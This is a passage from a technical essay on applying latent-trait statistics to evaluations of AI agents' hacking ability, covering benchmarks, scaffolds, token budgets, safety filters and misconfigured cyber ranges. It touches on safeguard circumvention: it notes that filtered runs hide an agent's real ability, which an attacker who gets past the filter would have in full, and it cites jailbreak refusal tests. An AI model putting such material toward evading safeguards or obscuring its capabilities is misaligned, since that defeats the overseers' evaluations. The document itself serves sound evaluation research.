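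Suppose a benchmark has 100 easy tasks (δ = −1), 100 middle ones (δ = 1) and 100 hard ones (δ = 3). An agent attempts 50 of the easy tasks and solves 44, and attempts 50 of the middle tasks and solves 25. Its raw score of 69% overstates how well it would do on the whole benchmark, because it attempted no hard tasks. Success rates of 88% and 50% fit an ability of 1, and an agent with that ability should solve about 12% of the hard tasks. Across the full benchmark, it would be expected to solve 88 easy tasks, 50 middle ones and 12 hard ones, so its imputed score is 150 out of 300, or 50%.

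Predicting the agent's results on the hard tasks is much better than reporting the raw 69%, but it assumes those tasks are as hard for this agent as for the others. If the agent has an unusual weakness that matters only on hard tasks, or has memorised their solutions, the imputed score will not show it. Evaluators also cannot use an imputed score to check the fit, because part of the score comes from the fit. In the July table, CAISI gives a standard error for every measured cyber score but none for DeepSeek's 32%, although predicting part of a score adds uncertainty.

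### One benchmark and a wide interval

Later in July, the British and American institutes used the cyber scale together in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covers a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, the institutes ran only a few of their tests. They estimated Kimi K3's position on the scale from ExploitBench alone, leaving out the result of its attack on the range The Last Ones.

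Kimi K3 captured 32% of the flags. It did not achieve arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome, on any of the 41 flaws, while the leading models achieved it on an average of 20. UK AISI and CAISI warn that Kimi K3's interval on the scale is wider than those of other models because all the evidence came from a single benchmark.

A small benchmark leaves considerable uncertainty about an agent's ability. If an agent attempts 41 pass-or-fail tasks of equal and known difficulty and solves about a third of them, the standard error of its estimated ability is about 0.33 logits, so the 95% interval is roughly 115 points either way. Adding the 285 tasks of CTF-Archive would shrink it to about 40 points. ExploitBench's flags provide more detail than a pass or fail, so the real interval may differ from 115 points, but flags for the same flaw overlap heavily in what they measure.

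Even a correctly calculated interval leaves out part of the uncertainty. It accounts for Kimi K3's good or bad luck on these 41 flaws, but it assumes that a model's skill at building exploits matches its skill at other kinds of hacking. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 would have looked almost equal if ExploitBench had been their only test. Kimi K3 could likewise be considerably better or worse at CTF tasks than its place on the scale suggests.

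### An unexplained change and an unpublished method

The Kimi K3 assessment compares the model with GLM-5.2, which it lists at 24% on ExploitBench. CAISI had reported 21.4% for GLM-5.2 two weeks earlier. UK AISI and CAISI do not explain the difference, which is small, but the higher score narrows Kimi K3's lead from 10.6 percentage points to 8.

Random variation between runs of the same test could explain the change. The earlier figure has a standard error of 0.9 percentage points. If the 24% came from a fresh set of runs with a similar error, the change is about twice its standard error, which is at the edge of what chance would produce. The stated error is probably too small, because it is about what 1,968 independent trials would give (16 × 41 × 3, the number of flags in three full runs of the benchmark), and flags for the same flaw are not independent. An agent that cannot trigger a flaw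 cannot use it to run code. A change of settings or scoring could also explain the difference. For the July assessment, CAISI had rebuilt ExploitBench in Inspect, AISI's evaluation software, with a limit of 300 messages per task. The Kimi K3 assessment does not specify whether the same setup produced the 24%.

A fuller account of the method might resolve such questions. In May, CAISI promised a more in-depth description "in the near future". The July assessment has a one-page appendix with the same formula and an explanation of how CAISI drew its trend lines, and the Kimi K3 assessment refers readers to earlier reports. In early December 2026, the news list of NIST, CAISI's parent agency, still did not include the promised description. By then NIST had renamed the centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

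Some of the missing details could change the scores. The published formula covers only success and failure, but ExploitBench and the software test PortBench award partial credit. CAISI has not explained how it includes a score such as 21.4% of the flags in the fit. It could treat each flag as a separate task, which would be simple but would make the results look more certain than they are. CAISI also has not explained where the scale's zero point is, so a reader cannot safely subtract a score in one report from a score in the next.

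### Placing repair tasks and agents on one scale

Other researchers have used latent-trait models to test defenders. In *CWE-bench*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026) inserted security flaws into 250 pieces of real open-source software and gave the software to eleven agents. The researchers told the agents what kinds of attack the software had to withstand, but not what the flaws were, where they were or how many there were. The agents had an hour to find and repair the flaws. An attempt passed only if the researchers' exploits no longer worked and the software's existing functions still worked.

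Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues had every agent attempt every task four times, then fitted a Rasch model to each agent's number of passes on each task. The model ranked the agents in the same order as their total passes, so the ranking added no information. But the model also estimated each task's difficulty on the same scale as the agents' ability.

Sixty-six tasks have an estimated difficulty above the ability of the strongest agent, Claude Opus 5.5, so it should fail each of them more than half the time. Refitting the model to 300 resampled versions of the data usually gave a count between 48 and 78. Twenty of the 66 tasks were never solved by any agent. These have no finite difficulty estimate, but that hardly affects the count, since they clearly belong above the strongest agent. The other 46 or so are more useful for the near future, because at least one agent has already solved each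 of them and small improvements should show up there early.

The fit also gives a better estimate of the distance between agents. The average pass rate was about 66% for the four best agents and about 45% for the five weakest, and the odds of success calculated from these averages differ by a factor of 2.3. On a task of median difficulty, the model predicts success rates of 77% and 42%, so the odds differ by a factor of 4.6. That is about 1.5 logits, or 266 points in CAISI's units. This figure measures only the distance between the two groups. It does not place them on CAISI's scale, because the two fits have no tasks or agents in common.

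Some of the results do not fit well with giving each agent a single ability score. GPT-6 Astra passed 138 tasks on all four attempts, failed 68 on all four, and had mixed results on only 44, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had mixed results on 92. GPT-6 Astra's success therefore depended much more on the task, and much less on luck, than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's did, and the gap between their abilities is too small to explain the difference. Agents also had different strengths. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 33 tasks that GPT-6 Astra never solved, and GPT-6 Astra solved 17 that Claude Opus 5.5 never did. Chance accounts for some of these, since an agent with a 30% chance of success on each attempt fails four times in a row about a quarter of the time.

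A task can also look hard because a model's safety filter blocks attempts at it. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues counted blocked attempts as failures. This is reasonable for measuring what a customer can get done with the agent, but it raises the task's estimated difficulty and lowers the agent's estimated ability.

### Using the fit to choose the next task

*SecProbe* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used a latent-trait model while testing was still under way. Agents also had to find and repair hidden flaws, but language models wrote the software, the flaws and the tests. The study ran nine language models with two scaffolds each, for a total of 18 agents. No agent achieved a full repair on more than 28.33% of the 353 tasks.

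Testing began with a batch of 150 tasks. After each batch, the researchers fitted a 2PL model and calculated how much they could learn from the existing tasks about an agent of any given ability. This quantity is called information, and for one task it equals a²p(1 − p), where a is the task's discrimination and p is the agent's chance of success. Information is highest when p is one half, and doubling the discrimination at that point quadruples it. The researchers added up the information from all the tasks and looked for ability levels that many agents had but where the total was low. They then chose tasks with about that difficulty and a high discrimination, or had the language models write new ones if none were suitable.

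The method reached the researchers' target for precision after 244 tasks, 25.6% fewer than adding tasks at random (328) and 29.5% fewer than generating them all at once (346). This comparison somewhat favours the method, because the target is defined by the same information gap that the method is designed to close.

Luo and colleagues also ran a more demanding test. They estimated the tasks' difficulty and discrimination without three of the nine language models, then measured how quickly each way of choosing tasks brought those three models' ability estimates close to the estimates from the full set. Choosing tasks by information took 140 tasks to reduce the typical error to 0.15 on the ability scale, compared with 181 for random choice and 194 for a fixed order. Using about a quarter fewer tasks would be valuable on cyber ranges, where runs are expensive, but a method that chooses among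 hundreds of small repair tasks has far fewer options when there are only a few ranges.

A 1PL model fit to the same results ranked the agents almost identically to the 2PL model, with a rank correlation of 0.96, and would have chosen 16 of the 20 tasks the 2PL model chose next. With only 18 agents, the 2PL model's estimates of its extra parameter, discrimination, may be unreliable.

Luo and colleagues also tested whether they could set a task's difficulty in advance. They wrote easy, medium and hard versions of 30 tasks, and had GPT-5.6 Sol attempt each version five times. Its pass rate fell from 44.0% to 27.3% and then to 13.3%, so the labels were right on average. But the three versions came out in the intended order in only 73.3% of cases. Some of the exceptions are probably noise from the small number of attempts. Even so, the labels are not reliable enough to replace measuring the difficulty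 of an individual task.

Neither CWE-bench nor SecProbe measures hacking ability, though the skills overlap. In SecProbe, DeepSeek V4 Pro repaired more tasks than Opus 4.8, but Opus 4.8 scored higher on CTF-Archive, 48% to 32%. Safety filters may explain part of this reversal, since CAISI tested Opus 4.8 with its outer filters off. An agent's measured repair ability is still weak evidence of how well it can attack.

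### What the fits take for granted

Unlike a table of percentages, all of these fits can compare agents that faced unequal tests. Their estimates still depend on the state of each task during the runs and on what the grader recorded. An expert reviewed 100 patches that had passed Luo and colleagues' automatic tests and found that 8 were incomplete repairs. If the response matrix records such a patch as a success, the fit lowers the task's estimated difficulty or raises the agent's estimated ability.

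A misconfigured target poses the same problem. Each task has a single difficulty for the whole matrix, and that number describes the target the agents attacked, including any misconfiguration the evaluators left in it. If every agent faced the same misconfiguration, the task looks easier than its designers intended, but the comparison between agents can still be fair. If only some agents faced it, the fit cannot represent the change in the target, so the change appears as a difference in ability.

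## What else the ability estimate depends on

The ability estimate θ also depends on the attacker's setup. It describes the whole agent, so the same language model can have different values of θ with different scaffolds, tools, token budgets or settings. Readers tend to attribute θ to the model alone, which is safe only if the rest of the setup was the same for every agent compared.

### Budget and scaffold

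UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models on two ranges, the 32-step company network and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved results by up to 59%. Progress grew with the logarithm of the budget, so each tenfold increase gave roughly the same improvement, and the gains had not levelled off at 100 million.

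With 10 million tokens, the average on the company network rose from 1.7 steps for GPT-4o (August 2024) to 9.8 for Opus 4.6 (February 2026). If Opus 4.6 got the full 59% gain from the larger token budget, it would complete about 5.8 more steps, compared with the 8.1 gained from eighteen months of model improvements. An evaluator who raised the budget between two tests could easily mistake the effect of the extra tokens for the greater skill of a newer model.

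The estimate also depends on whether the budget limits turns, cost or time. Lee and Brumley (2026) stop each *ExploitBench* run after 300 turns, where a turn is one round of thinking plus one tool call. They argue that a cost limit would penalize models with expensive tokens and a time limit would penalize models on slow servers. Under ExploitGym's two-hour limit, some models got about eight times as many turns as others.

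A turn limit can also distort results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5% on a newer set of browser flaws, and calls the figure "an artifact of the 300-turn limit". Sol scored 11.5% with fewer limits. The GPT-6 Astra model scored 39.0%, so its odds of success are about 11 times Sol's if Sol's score is 5.5%, and about 5 times if it is 11.5%.

The effect of a scaffold can depend on the model inside it. Lee and Brumley ran every model with and without coaching, a set of automatic messages from the scaffold. The messages told the agent to submit whatever it had after fifty turns without a submission, to consolidate its work once it had used 75% of its turns, and to keep going if it stopped early. The table counts the flaws, out of 41, for which the agent gained some control over memory inside the browser engine in at least one of three runs:

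| Model | Without coaching | With coaching | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13 | 22 | +0.9 |
| Mythos Preview | 35 | 37 | +0.5 |
| Opus 4.7 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16 | 8 | −1.0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro outperformed GPT-5.5 without coaching but fell far behind it with coaching. Connection failures that ended runs early became about three times as common with coaching, so part of Gemini's drop was unrelated to skill. A latent-trait model would still count those runs as failures and lower its estimate of the agent's ability, θ.

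### Splitting ability into two parts

Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, tried to separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's. They replaced the single ability in the 1PL model with a sum:

P(success) = σ(θₘ + θₛ − δ)

An agent's ability has two parts, θₘ for the language model and θₛ for the scaffold. Separating them makes it easier to link leaderboards that have no agents in common, because they often share models or scaffolds.

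The researchers used results from four coding benchmarks. Their most direct test used SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.0, where agents had used different scaffolds. They hid a fifth of the agents at a time and predicted the hidden agents' results, keeping only agents whose model and scaffold both appeared in the remaining data, but never together. They measured accuracy with AUC, the chance that a random successful run had a higher predicted probability of success than a random failed one, so guessing scores 0.5.

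| Prediction method | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Each task's average solve rate | 0.852 | 0.839 |
| Model part plus scaffold part | 0.930 | 0.923 |
| Ordinary fit that had seen the hidden results | 0.949 | 0.935 |

The sum closed at least 80% of the gap between the crude method and the best achievable fit. This somewhat overstates how well the sum works, because the crude method treats all agents as equally able, and knowing which models are strong would by itself close part of the gap. In a more informative second test, the researchers hid individual results instead of whole agents. Giving every combination of model and scaffold its own θ then improved the AUC by no more than 0.001 on these two benchmarks, so adding the two parts seems to lose very little accuracy for coding agents.

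The coaching results show how the sum could fail for hacking. If coaching had a single θₛ, it would change the ability of GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro by the same amount, but it raised one by 0.9 logits and lowered the other by 1.0. Ge and colleagues warn that the sum may stop working as developers train models alongside specialized scaffolds. The model's and scaffold's contributions also can't be separated if every model runs only in its own developer's scaffold, because the results then give only their total.

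A ranking of 18 models by the consultancy Booz Allen suggests that scaffolds can matter a great deal in hacking, though the evidence is weaker. In *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), each model controlled an attacking machine by issuing one command at a time, with no scaffold or menu of tools. The score averaged the model's success at finding flaws in compiled software and its progress through a defended company network. Claude Mythos came first with 80 points, and Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th with 13. But when the firm gave a Claude Sonnet model a scaffold, which it calls an attack harness, the model's performance "rivaled" that of Mythos. Constantin (2026), in *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*, identifies that model as the one ranked 15th.

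Booz Allen gives no score for the improved agent and appears to compare it with Mythos running without a scaffold. Mythos might have moved ahead again with the same scaffold. The result is a good reason not to assume that a ranking of bare models also holds for the agents attackers would build from them, but it can't show how large the scaffold's effect is.

### Safeguards

A safety filter that blocks attempts lowers θ, as in CWE-bench, and the 1PL model represents its effect badly. Take the stronger agent from the earlier example, with θ = 2, and suppose that a filter blocks half of its runs at random. If the tasks' difficulties are already known, a 1PL fit to the filtered results gives an ability of about −0.2:

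| | Easy task (δ = −1) | Middle task (δ = 1) | Hard task (δ = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success with the filter off | 95% | 73% | 27% |
| Success with the filter on | 48% | 37% | 13% |
| Success predicted by the fit | 70% | 24% | 4% |

The fit ranks the filtered agent below the weaker agent, whose ability is 0, even though the filtered agent solves the hard task 13% of the time and the weaker agent only 5%. A low θ from filtered runs can therefore hide a serious ability to solve hard tasks, and an attacker who gets past the filter would have all of that ability.

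More capable models may also have stricter filters. In tests that tried to trick the models into giving forbidden hacking help, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). If both were evaluated with their default settings, the stronger model could get the lower θ. OpenAI ran its main exploit tests without production safeguards. This is the right choice for estimating what the model can do, but it doesn't measure what an ordinary customer can get from it.

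### Few agents and many tasks

Latent-trait models were designed for exams with thousands of pupils, but CWE-bench had 11 agents, SecProbe had 18, and CAISI's first fit had 35 models. If each of N agents attempts a task once, the standard error of the task's difficulty is at best 2/√N logits, when every agent has an even chance of success. That is 0.06 logits for 1,000 pupils and 0.47 for 18 agents, so the 95% interval with 18 agents is almost 2 logits wide at best. Abilities are easier to estimate because each agent usually attempts many tasks.

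Agents' abilities also tend to cluster. In Lee and Brumley's main results, Mythos Preview ran its own code on 18 of the 41 flaws, while none of the eight publicly available models did so on any. If a task is too hard for every agent in the lower cluster and easy for every agent in the upper one, the results show only that its difficulty lies somewhere between the two clusters.

Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, tested how well the usual fitting methods work on data like this. They took task parameters and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks and generated artificial response matrices from three common latent-trait models. Because they knew the true values, they could check how closely each method recovered them. The study covered 18,000 simulated conditions and four methods.

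Two of the methods, marginal maximum likelihood and Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), are classical. The first averages over a bell curve of abilities, as described earlier, and the second draws thousands of plausible sets of values. Jiang and colleagues found that classical methods can become impossible to run on large benchmarks.

The other two methods scale better. Variational inference approximates the uncertainty in each value with a simple curve. The neural method, which *Lost in Benchmarks?* proposed, trains a network to estimate the parameters. Fast methods can give unreliable rankings and task estimates when there are few models or their abilities do not follow a bell curve.

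Both conditions are common in cyber testing, and variational inference is popular. Krsteski and Meyer used it, as did Ge and colleagues. Variational inference suits a matrix with 497 agents and thousands of tasks. A cyber suite with 20 agents and 300 tasks is small enough for MCMC, so its evaluators have little reason to accept the variational approximation.

Even MCMC cannot make up for missing data. The simulations are also a best case in one respect, because latent-trait models generated the results and the fitted model therefore had the right general form. Real agents may break its assumptions, for example by having several distinct skills.

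### Borrowing strength from related results

A hierarchical Bayesian model is one way to handle small samples. AISI researchers Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues built a framework for such models, which they recommend in *HiBayES* (2025) even for evaluations with fewer than 20 results. The model groups repeated runs by task and tasks by domain, such as web exploitation, with several agents attempting all of the tasks. It estimates every level at once, so results in one domain inform the estimates for the others, which statisticians call partial pooling.

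Suppose an agent succeeds half the time at hacking overall, and solves 6 of 8 web tasks. On their own, the web results suggest a success rate of 75%, or log-odds of 1.1. A hierarchical model assumes that the agent's log-odds in the various domains follow a bell curve around its overall level, which is 0 here. It then multiplies the web result by a weight:

weight = τ² / (τ² + s²)

The symbol s is the standard error of the web result, and τ is the standard deviation of the bell curve, which describes how much the agent's skill varies between domains. The estimated success rate on web tasks depends on both:

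| Assumed variation between domains | 6 of 8 solved | 60 of 80 solved |
|---|---|---|
| τ = 0.5 | 57% | 70% |
| τ = 1 | 66% | 74% |

With 80 tasks the choice of τ makes little difference, but with 8 it moves the estimate by 9 percentage points. The model can estimate τ from the data if there are many domains, but with only three or four, the answer depends heavily on the prior the analyst chose for τ. Luettgau and colleagues list the need to specify priors among the method's drawbacks, but they also see it as an advantage because the analyst has to state assumptions openly.

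Partial pooling assumes that the domains resemble each other. If an agent is exceptional at web attacks, the model pulls the estimate of its web ability towards the agent's ordinary level until there is enough evidence that the difference is real. This reduces false alarms from lucky runs, but it can also delay recognition of a dangerous specialist, which may be the worse mistake when the test is meant to spot danger.

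Priors on ability have a similar effect across agents. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) gives the equation that determines the estimate. For a 1PL model it reduces to:

successes observed − successes predicted = (θ − μ) / σ²

The prior is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. With σ = 1, an agent gets an estimate 2 logits above the mean only if it has solved two more tasks than an agent of that ability would be expected to solve. On a suite of eight tasks, that is a quarter of the test, so the prior will pull a strong agent's estimate well down towards the average. The prior has little effect on CTF-Archive, which has 285 tasks. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues still recommend priors as standard practice, even with up to 192 language models. A fit without priors would be less stable for a cyber suite with 18 agents, so the practical course is to try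 several priors and see whether the conclusion changes.

### One number for several skills

A 1PL model assumes that the difference in log-odds between two agents is the same on every task. OpenAI and Irregular compared GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on tests of several kinds of hacking. The first, second and fourth rows below contain results from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, and the other two contain OpenAI's:

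| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gap in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion tasks | 51% | 52% | 0.0 |
| FrontierCyber: attacks on current software and hardware | 15% | 38% | 1.2 |
| ExploitGym: exploits for known flaws | 30.3% | 42.4% | 0.5 |
| CyScenarioBench: long attacks with many stages | 27% | 59% | 1.4 |
| SRE-Bench: reverse engineering of compiled software | 55.9% | 88.0% | 1.8 |

Some of this variation probably comes from averaging. If half of the evasion tasks were easy for both models and half were too hard for either, the average could hide even a large gap in evasion ability. There are also few evasion tasks, since they are one of three groups in a set of 22. Uneven progress is another plausible explanation, because web exploitation, reverse engineering and network attack draw on different knowledge, and a developer can improve a model at one without improving it at the others.

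A small invented example shows how a single θ can then rank agents wrongly. A suite contains 80 web tasks and 20 reverse-engineering tasks, all with a difficulty of 1. Three agents have separate abilities for the two skills:

| Agent | Web ability | Reverse-engineering ability | Score on the suite | Success on a new reverse-engineering target (δ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web specialist | 2 | 0 | 64% | 27% |
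| All-rounder | 1 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Reverse-engineering specialist | 0 | 2 | 36% | 73% |

A 1PL fit to the suite ranks the web specialist first, 0.6 logits above the all-rounder and 1.1 above the other specialist. On the new target, the true order is the reverse. The fit mostly measures web skill because the suite contains mostly web tasks. More runs on the same suite would only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

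Multidimensional models give each agent several abilities. In the version that Jo and Wilson describe, each task has a separate discrimination for each ability:

P(success) = σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − b)

a₁ and a₂ set how much each skill helps with the task, and b sets the task's overall difficulty. Strength in one skill can compensate for weakness in the other. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) gives the example of recognizing a person by either face or voice.

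Many attacks instead require every step to succeed, such as breaking into a website and then reverse-engineering a program found there. The all-rounder would complete that attack 25% of the time and each specialist 20%. If either step alone were enough to get in, each specialist would succeed 80% of the time and the all-rounder 75%. Jo and Wilson discuss cognitive diagnostic models, which let the analyst choose between these rules. These models treat each skill as something the test-taker has or lacks, and include a chance of failing despite having the skills and a chance of succeeding without them.

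These models need much more data. With 20 agents and 300 tasks, a 1PL model has 320 parameters to estimate. A five-skill version of the formula above has 1,900, because each agent has five abilities and each task has five discriminations and a difficulty. If every agent attempts every task once, there are only 20 results for estimating each task's six parameters.

The skills found by such a fit also have no names. In the example, the computer could describe the agents by web ability and reverse-engineering ability, or by overall ability and degree of specialization, and predict the same results either way. *A Measurement Perspective on Benchmarking LLM-Generated Text Detectors using Item Response Theory* (2026) rotates the fitted dimensions to make them easier to interpret. The researchers chose five dimensions by checking how well models with different numbers of dimensions predicted results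 left out of the fit.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used a less demanding method. They fitted a separate 2PL model to each of eight benchmarks, then correlated the ability estimates across language models. This method still needs many models or agents. If a sample of 18 agents showed a correlation of 0.8, the 95% interval would run from about 0.5 to 0.9, too wide to show whether two benchmarks measure nearly the same skill. With 192 models, it would run from 0.74 to 0.85.

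Most cyber evaluators have too few agents for either method, but they can still sort tasks by skill in advance and report one ability for each group. Splitting 300 tasks into three equal groups makes each standard error about 1.7 times as large, which is often worth accepting to avoid a ranking like the one above. However, the tasks have to be sorted correctly, and a long attack may not fit into any one group.

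A single ability score is still a fair summary when agents differ widely in overall ability. A model from 2026 is likely to beat one from 2024 at every kind of hacking, so it hardly matters how the suite weights each kind. Jo and Wilson also cite research that suggests language models have a general intelligence factor. Differences between skills matter most among the leading agents, which have similar overall abilities and are usually the ones considered in release decisions.

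### A perfect score on ExploitBench

When Lee and Brumley published ExploitBench in May 2026, the best model could use fewer than half of the 41 flaws to run its own code. On 1 September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 100%. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 78.5%.

A perfect score gives only a lower bound on ability. If the 41 flaws were equally difficult and GPT-6 Astra had exploited each in a single attempt, its true success rate would be at least 93%, with 95% confidence, which would put its ability at least 2.6 logits above the flaws' difficulty. GPT-5.6 Sol's score corresponds to 1.3 logits above, so GPT-6 Astra would be ahead by at least 1.3 logits, or roughly 220 points on CAISI's scale. It could be much further ahead, but we couldn't determine how far by running the same benchmark again.

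OpenAI was also concerned that the model might have seen solutions to the old flaws, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws in the same browser engine, disclosed between June and August 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 39.0% on this test, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5% or 11.5%.

GPT-6 Astra's fall from 100% to 39.0% is little evidence that memorization helped it more than it helped GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score also fell steeply. Sol's fall was 3.3 logits, using its score of 11.5% on the new flaws. If those flaws are 3.3 logits harder for every agent, Astra's 39.0% corresponds to about 95% on the original benchmark, which is close to its actual score of 100%.

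This comparison cannot rule out that memorization helped both models. It is also rough, because the new test counts only the ability to run code, while the original also has flags for lesser achievements. Some of the new flaws may be impossible to exploit fully under the test's conditions. If so, the highest possible score is below 100% by an unknown amount.

Getting an upper bound on ability also requires harder tasks. Irregular's FrontierCyber still has plenty of such tasks, since GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges and none in the hardest category, "Elite".

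### Is ability real or a product of the model?

All of these problems concern how well a fit estimates θ. Jo and Wilson raise the more basic objection that nobody observes θ. A statistical model defines it, and a different model would define something else. Calling θ "ability" can make a modelling choice sound like a discovery about the agent.

They demonstrate this by analysing seven open language models on tasks from two benchmarks under four theories of capability. Average accuracy and a latent-trait model mostly ranked the language models in the same order. But one language model had the same accuracy on two tasks and a lower estimated ability on one of them, because that task had easier questions.

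The estimates from the two theories with separate skills differed more sharply. Both used the same answers, but one gave markedly higher scores for social reasoning. It included another skill, world knowledge, so some wrong answers could be attributed to a lack of that instead. The other theory had no such skill, so those wrong answers lowered its estimates of social reasoning. Similarly, in a cyber evaluation, an agent that fails to break into a web server might lack exploitation skill or knowledge of that particular software, and the analyst's list of skills would determine which estimate the failure lowers.

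This might seem to be a reason to report plain accuracy and avoid models altogether. Jo and Wilson reply that accuracy depends on a theory too. Reporting an average as a measure of capability assumes classical test theory, in which an observed score equals a true score plus random error:

observed score = true score + error

Averaging scores to estimate ability assumes that errors average out to zero and are unrelated to the true score, and that every question is equally informative. Jo and Wilson argue that AI systems systematically violate the assumption about errors. A change in wording, settings or context can shift a model's results in a consistent direction, and repeating the same test will not cancel out that shift. Latent-trait models usually make a similar assumption about errors, so they have the same problem.

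Some evaluators would answer that a benchmark is a practical tool for quick comparisons and needs no theory. Jo and Wilson accept this use but point out that people often reuse the scores later to make broader claims. An average over a fixed set of tasks adequately describes how the agent did on those tasks, but it becomes a claim about capability when somebody uses it to predict performance on a different target.

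Evaluators can partly choose between theories by comparing how well each theory's model predicts hidden results. Ge and colleagues hid results, predicted them from fitted abilities and counted the errors. A θ that predicts well is more than an arbitrary construction. But the hidden results came from benchmarks already included in the fit. When they held out a whole benchmark and estimated its tasks' difficulty from their content, the AUC fell to about 0.7, compared with 0.91 for a fit that included the benchmark's results. An accurate fit to known tasks is therefore limited evidence about a target that no agent has attacked.

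## What a misconfigured target does to the estimates

When a setup error makes a target easier, the agent succeeds more often, and an analyst unaware of the error will credit the extra successes to the agent's ability. We can use the 1PL model to calculate how large this mistake is and which comparisons it spoils. Professional evaluators make such errors too. In August 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that Irregular had meant to run a set of CTF-style tests offline, but a misconfiguration had given the agents internet access.

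### A three-logit error

Suppose a team designs a range with difficulty δ = 4, but a technician leaves an internal system exposed, so the deployed range has difficulty δ′ = 1. An agent with ability 2 would succeed in σ(2 − 4), or 12%, of runs on the range as designed, but it succeeds in σ(2 − 1), or 73%, of runs on the deployed range.

The analyst sees the 73% and looks for an ability that would explain it. A success rate of 73% means that the agent's ability exceeds the range's difficulty by 1. The analyst still believes that the difficulty is 4, and so concludes that the ability is 5. In symbols, the analyst chooses the estimate θ̂ that satisfies

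θ̂ − δ = θ − δ′

and therefore gets

θ̂ = θ + (δ − δ′)

The estimate is too high by δ − δ′, which is 3 logits here, regardless of the agent's true ability. An analyst who used this estimate to predict the agent's results on other tasks would overstate its odds of success by a factor of e³, or about 20. On CAISI's scale the error is 521 points, more than the gap between GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

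More runs would not correct this error. After 100 runs with a 73% success rate, the analyst would report an ability of 5 with a 95% interval from about 4.6 to 5.4. The interval would be narrow, but the true value of 2 would be far below it.

The same formula covers faults that make a target harder. If a service the attack depends on fails to start, δ′ is higher than δ and the analyst underestimates the agent's ability.

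A fault may also affect only some of the runs. If the team repairs the exposed system halfway through testing, the agent succeeds in 73% of the early runs and 12% of the later ones, for an average of about 43%. If the team then analyzes all the runs as if they used the designed range, it estimates the agent's ability at 3.7, which is still 1.7 logits too high. A team that recorded which version of the range each run used can easily fix this by entering the early and late runs in the matrix as separate tasks.

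Few evaluators rate a new range's difficulty with a number like 4. But a reader makes the same inference without the formula when they learn that an agent beat "the hardest range yet" in every run and conclude that the agent must be extremely strong. If the range was easier than its reputation, the reader's estimate is too high by the same amount as the formula's.

### Which comparisons survive

How much harm the fault does depends on which agents met it.

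If every agent attacked the same faulty range, they can still be compared with each other. An agent with an ability of 2 succeeds 73% of the time and an agent with an ability of 0 succeeds 27% of the time, so their log-odds differ by 2, as they would on the range as designed. An analyst who estimates the range's difficulty from the agents' results, using other tasks to set the scale, gets a difficulty of 1 and the correct abilities. An analyst who fixes the difficulty at 4 and has no other evidence gets abilities of 5 and 3. Both are 3 too high, but the gap between them is still 2. The error does distort comparisons between either agent and a third one that never ran the range. Neither analyst learns how the agents would do on the range as designed.

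Comparisons over time suffer most when only the newest agent attacked the misconfigured target. For example, an older agent with an ability of 2 might attack the correct range and succeed 12% of the time, while a new agent with the same ability later attacks the faulty version and succeeds 73% of the time. If the range is the only evidence, the new agent seems to be 3 logits ahead. Re-estimating the difficulty does not remove this false gap, because both versions of the range share one difficulty value. If that value is 4, the older agent's estimate stays at the correct 2 but the new agent's rises to 5. If it is 1, the new agent's estimate is correct but the older agent's falls to −1.

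Old and new agents can easily end up being tested on different builds by accident, because teams rebuild their ranges between rounds of testing and may not pay to rerun the old agents.

When only one agent has run the range, its results there cannot separate a strong agent from a weak target. If other tasks put the agent's ability at 2, a fit that estimates the range's difficulty freely will set it to 1, which is correct for the range as deployed. The misconfiguration doesn't distort the ability estimate, but only because the range contributes nothing to that estimate. To use the range as evidence of ability, the analyst needs a difficulty value from another source, usually the designers' judgement, and the error in that value carries over to the ability estimate.

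Comparing the two difficulties can still be useful. If a range's designers rated its difficulty at 4 but the results of a well-measured agent put it at 1, the network's configuration is worth checking. The agent might be unusually good at that kind of attack, but an unnecessary check does less harm than publishing a false result.

The most deceptive fault is one that only strong agents can use. Perhaps the exposed system is reachable only through an odd sequence of network requests, which weaker agents never try. Take four agents with abilities from 0 to 3:

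| Agent's ability | Success on the designed range (δ = 4) | Success with the fault | Success predicted by a 2PL fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% | 1% |
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 12% |
| 2 | 12% | 73% | 60% |
| 3 | 27% | 88% | 94% |

Success rises with ability, as it should on any sound task. If the agents' abilities are known from other tasks, fitting a 2PL model to the faulty results gives the range a difficulty of about 1.8 and a discrimination of about 2.4. With ten runs per agent, the differences between the last two columns could be due to chance, so fit statistics, which flag tasks with surprising patterns of success, would probably not flag this one. The high discrimination makes the range look like an excellent test, and a 2PL model would give it extra weight when estimating later agents' abilities.

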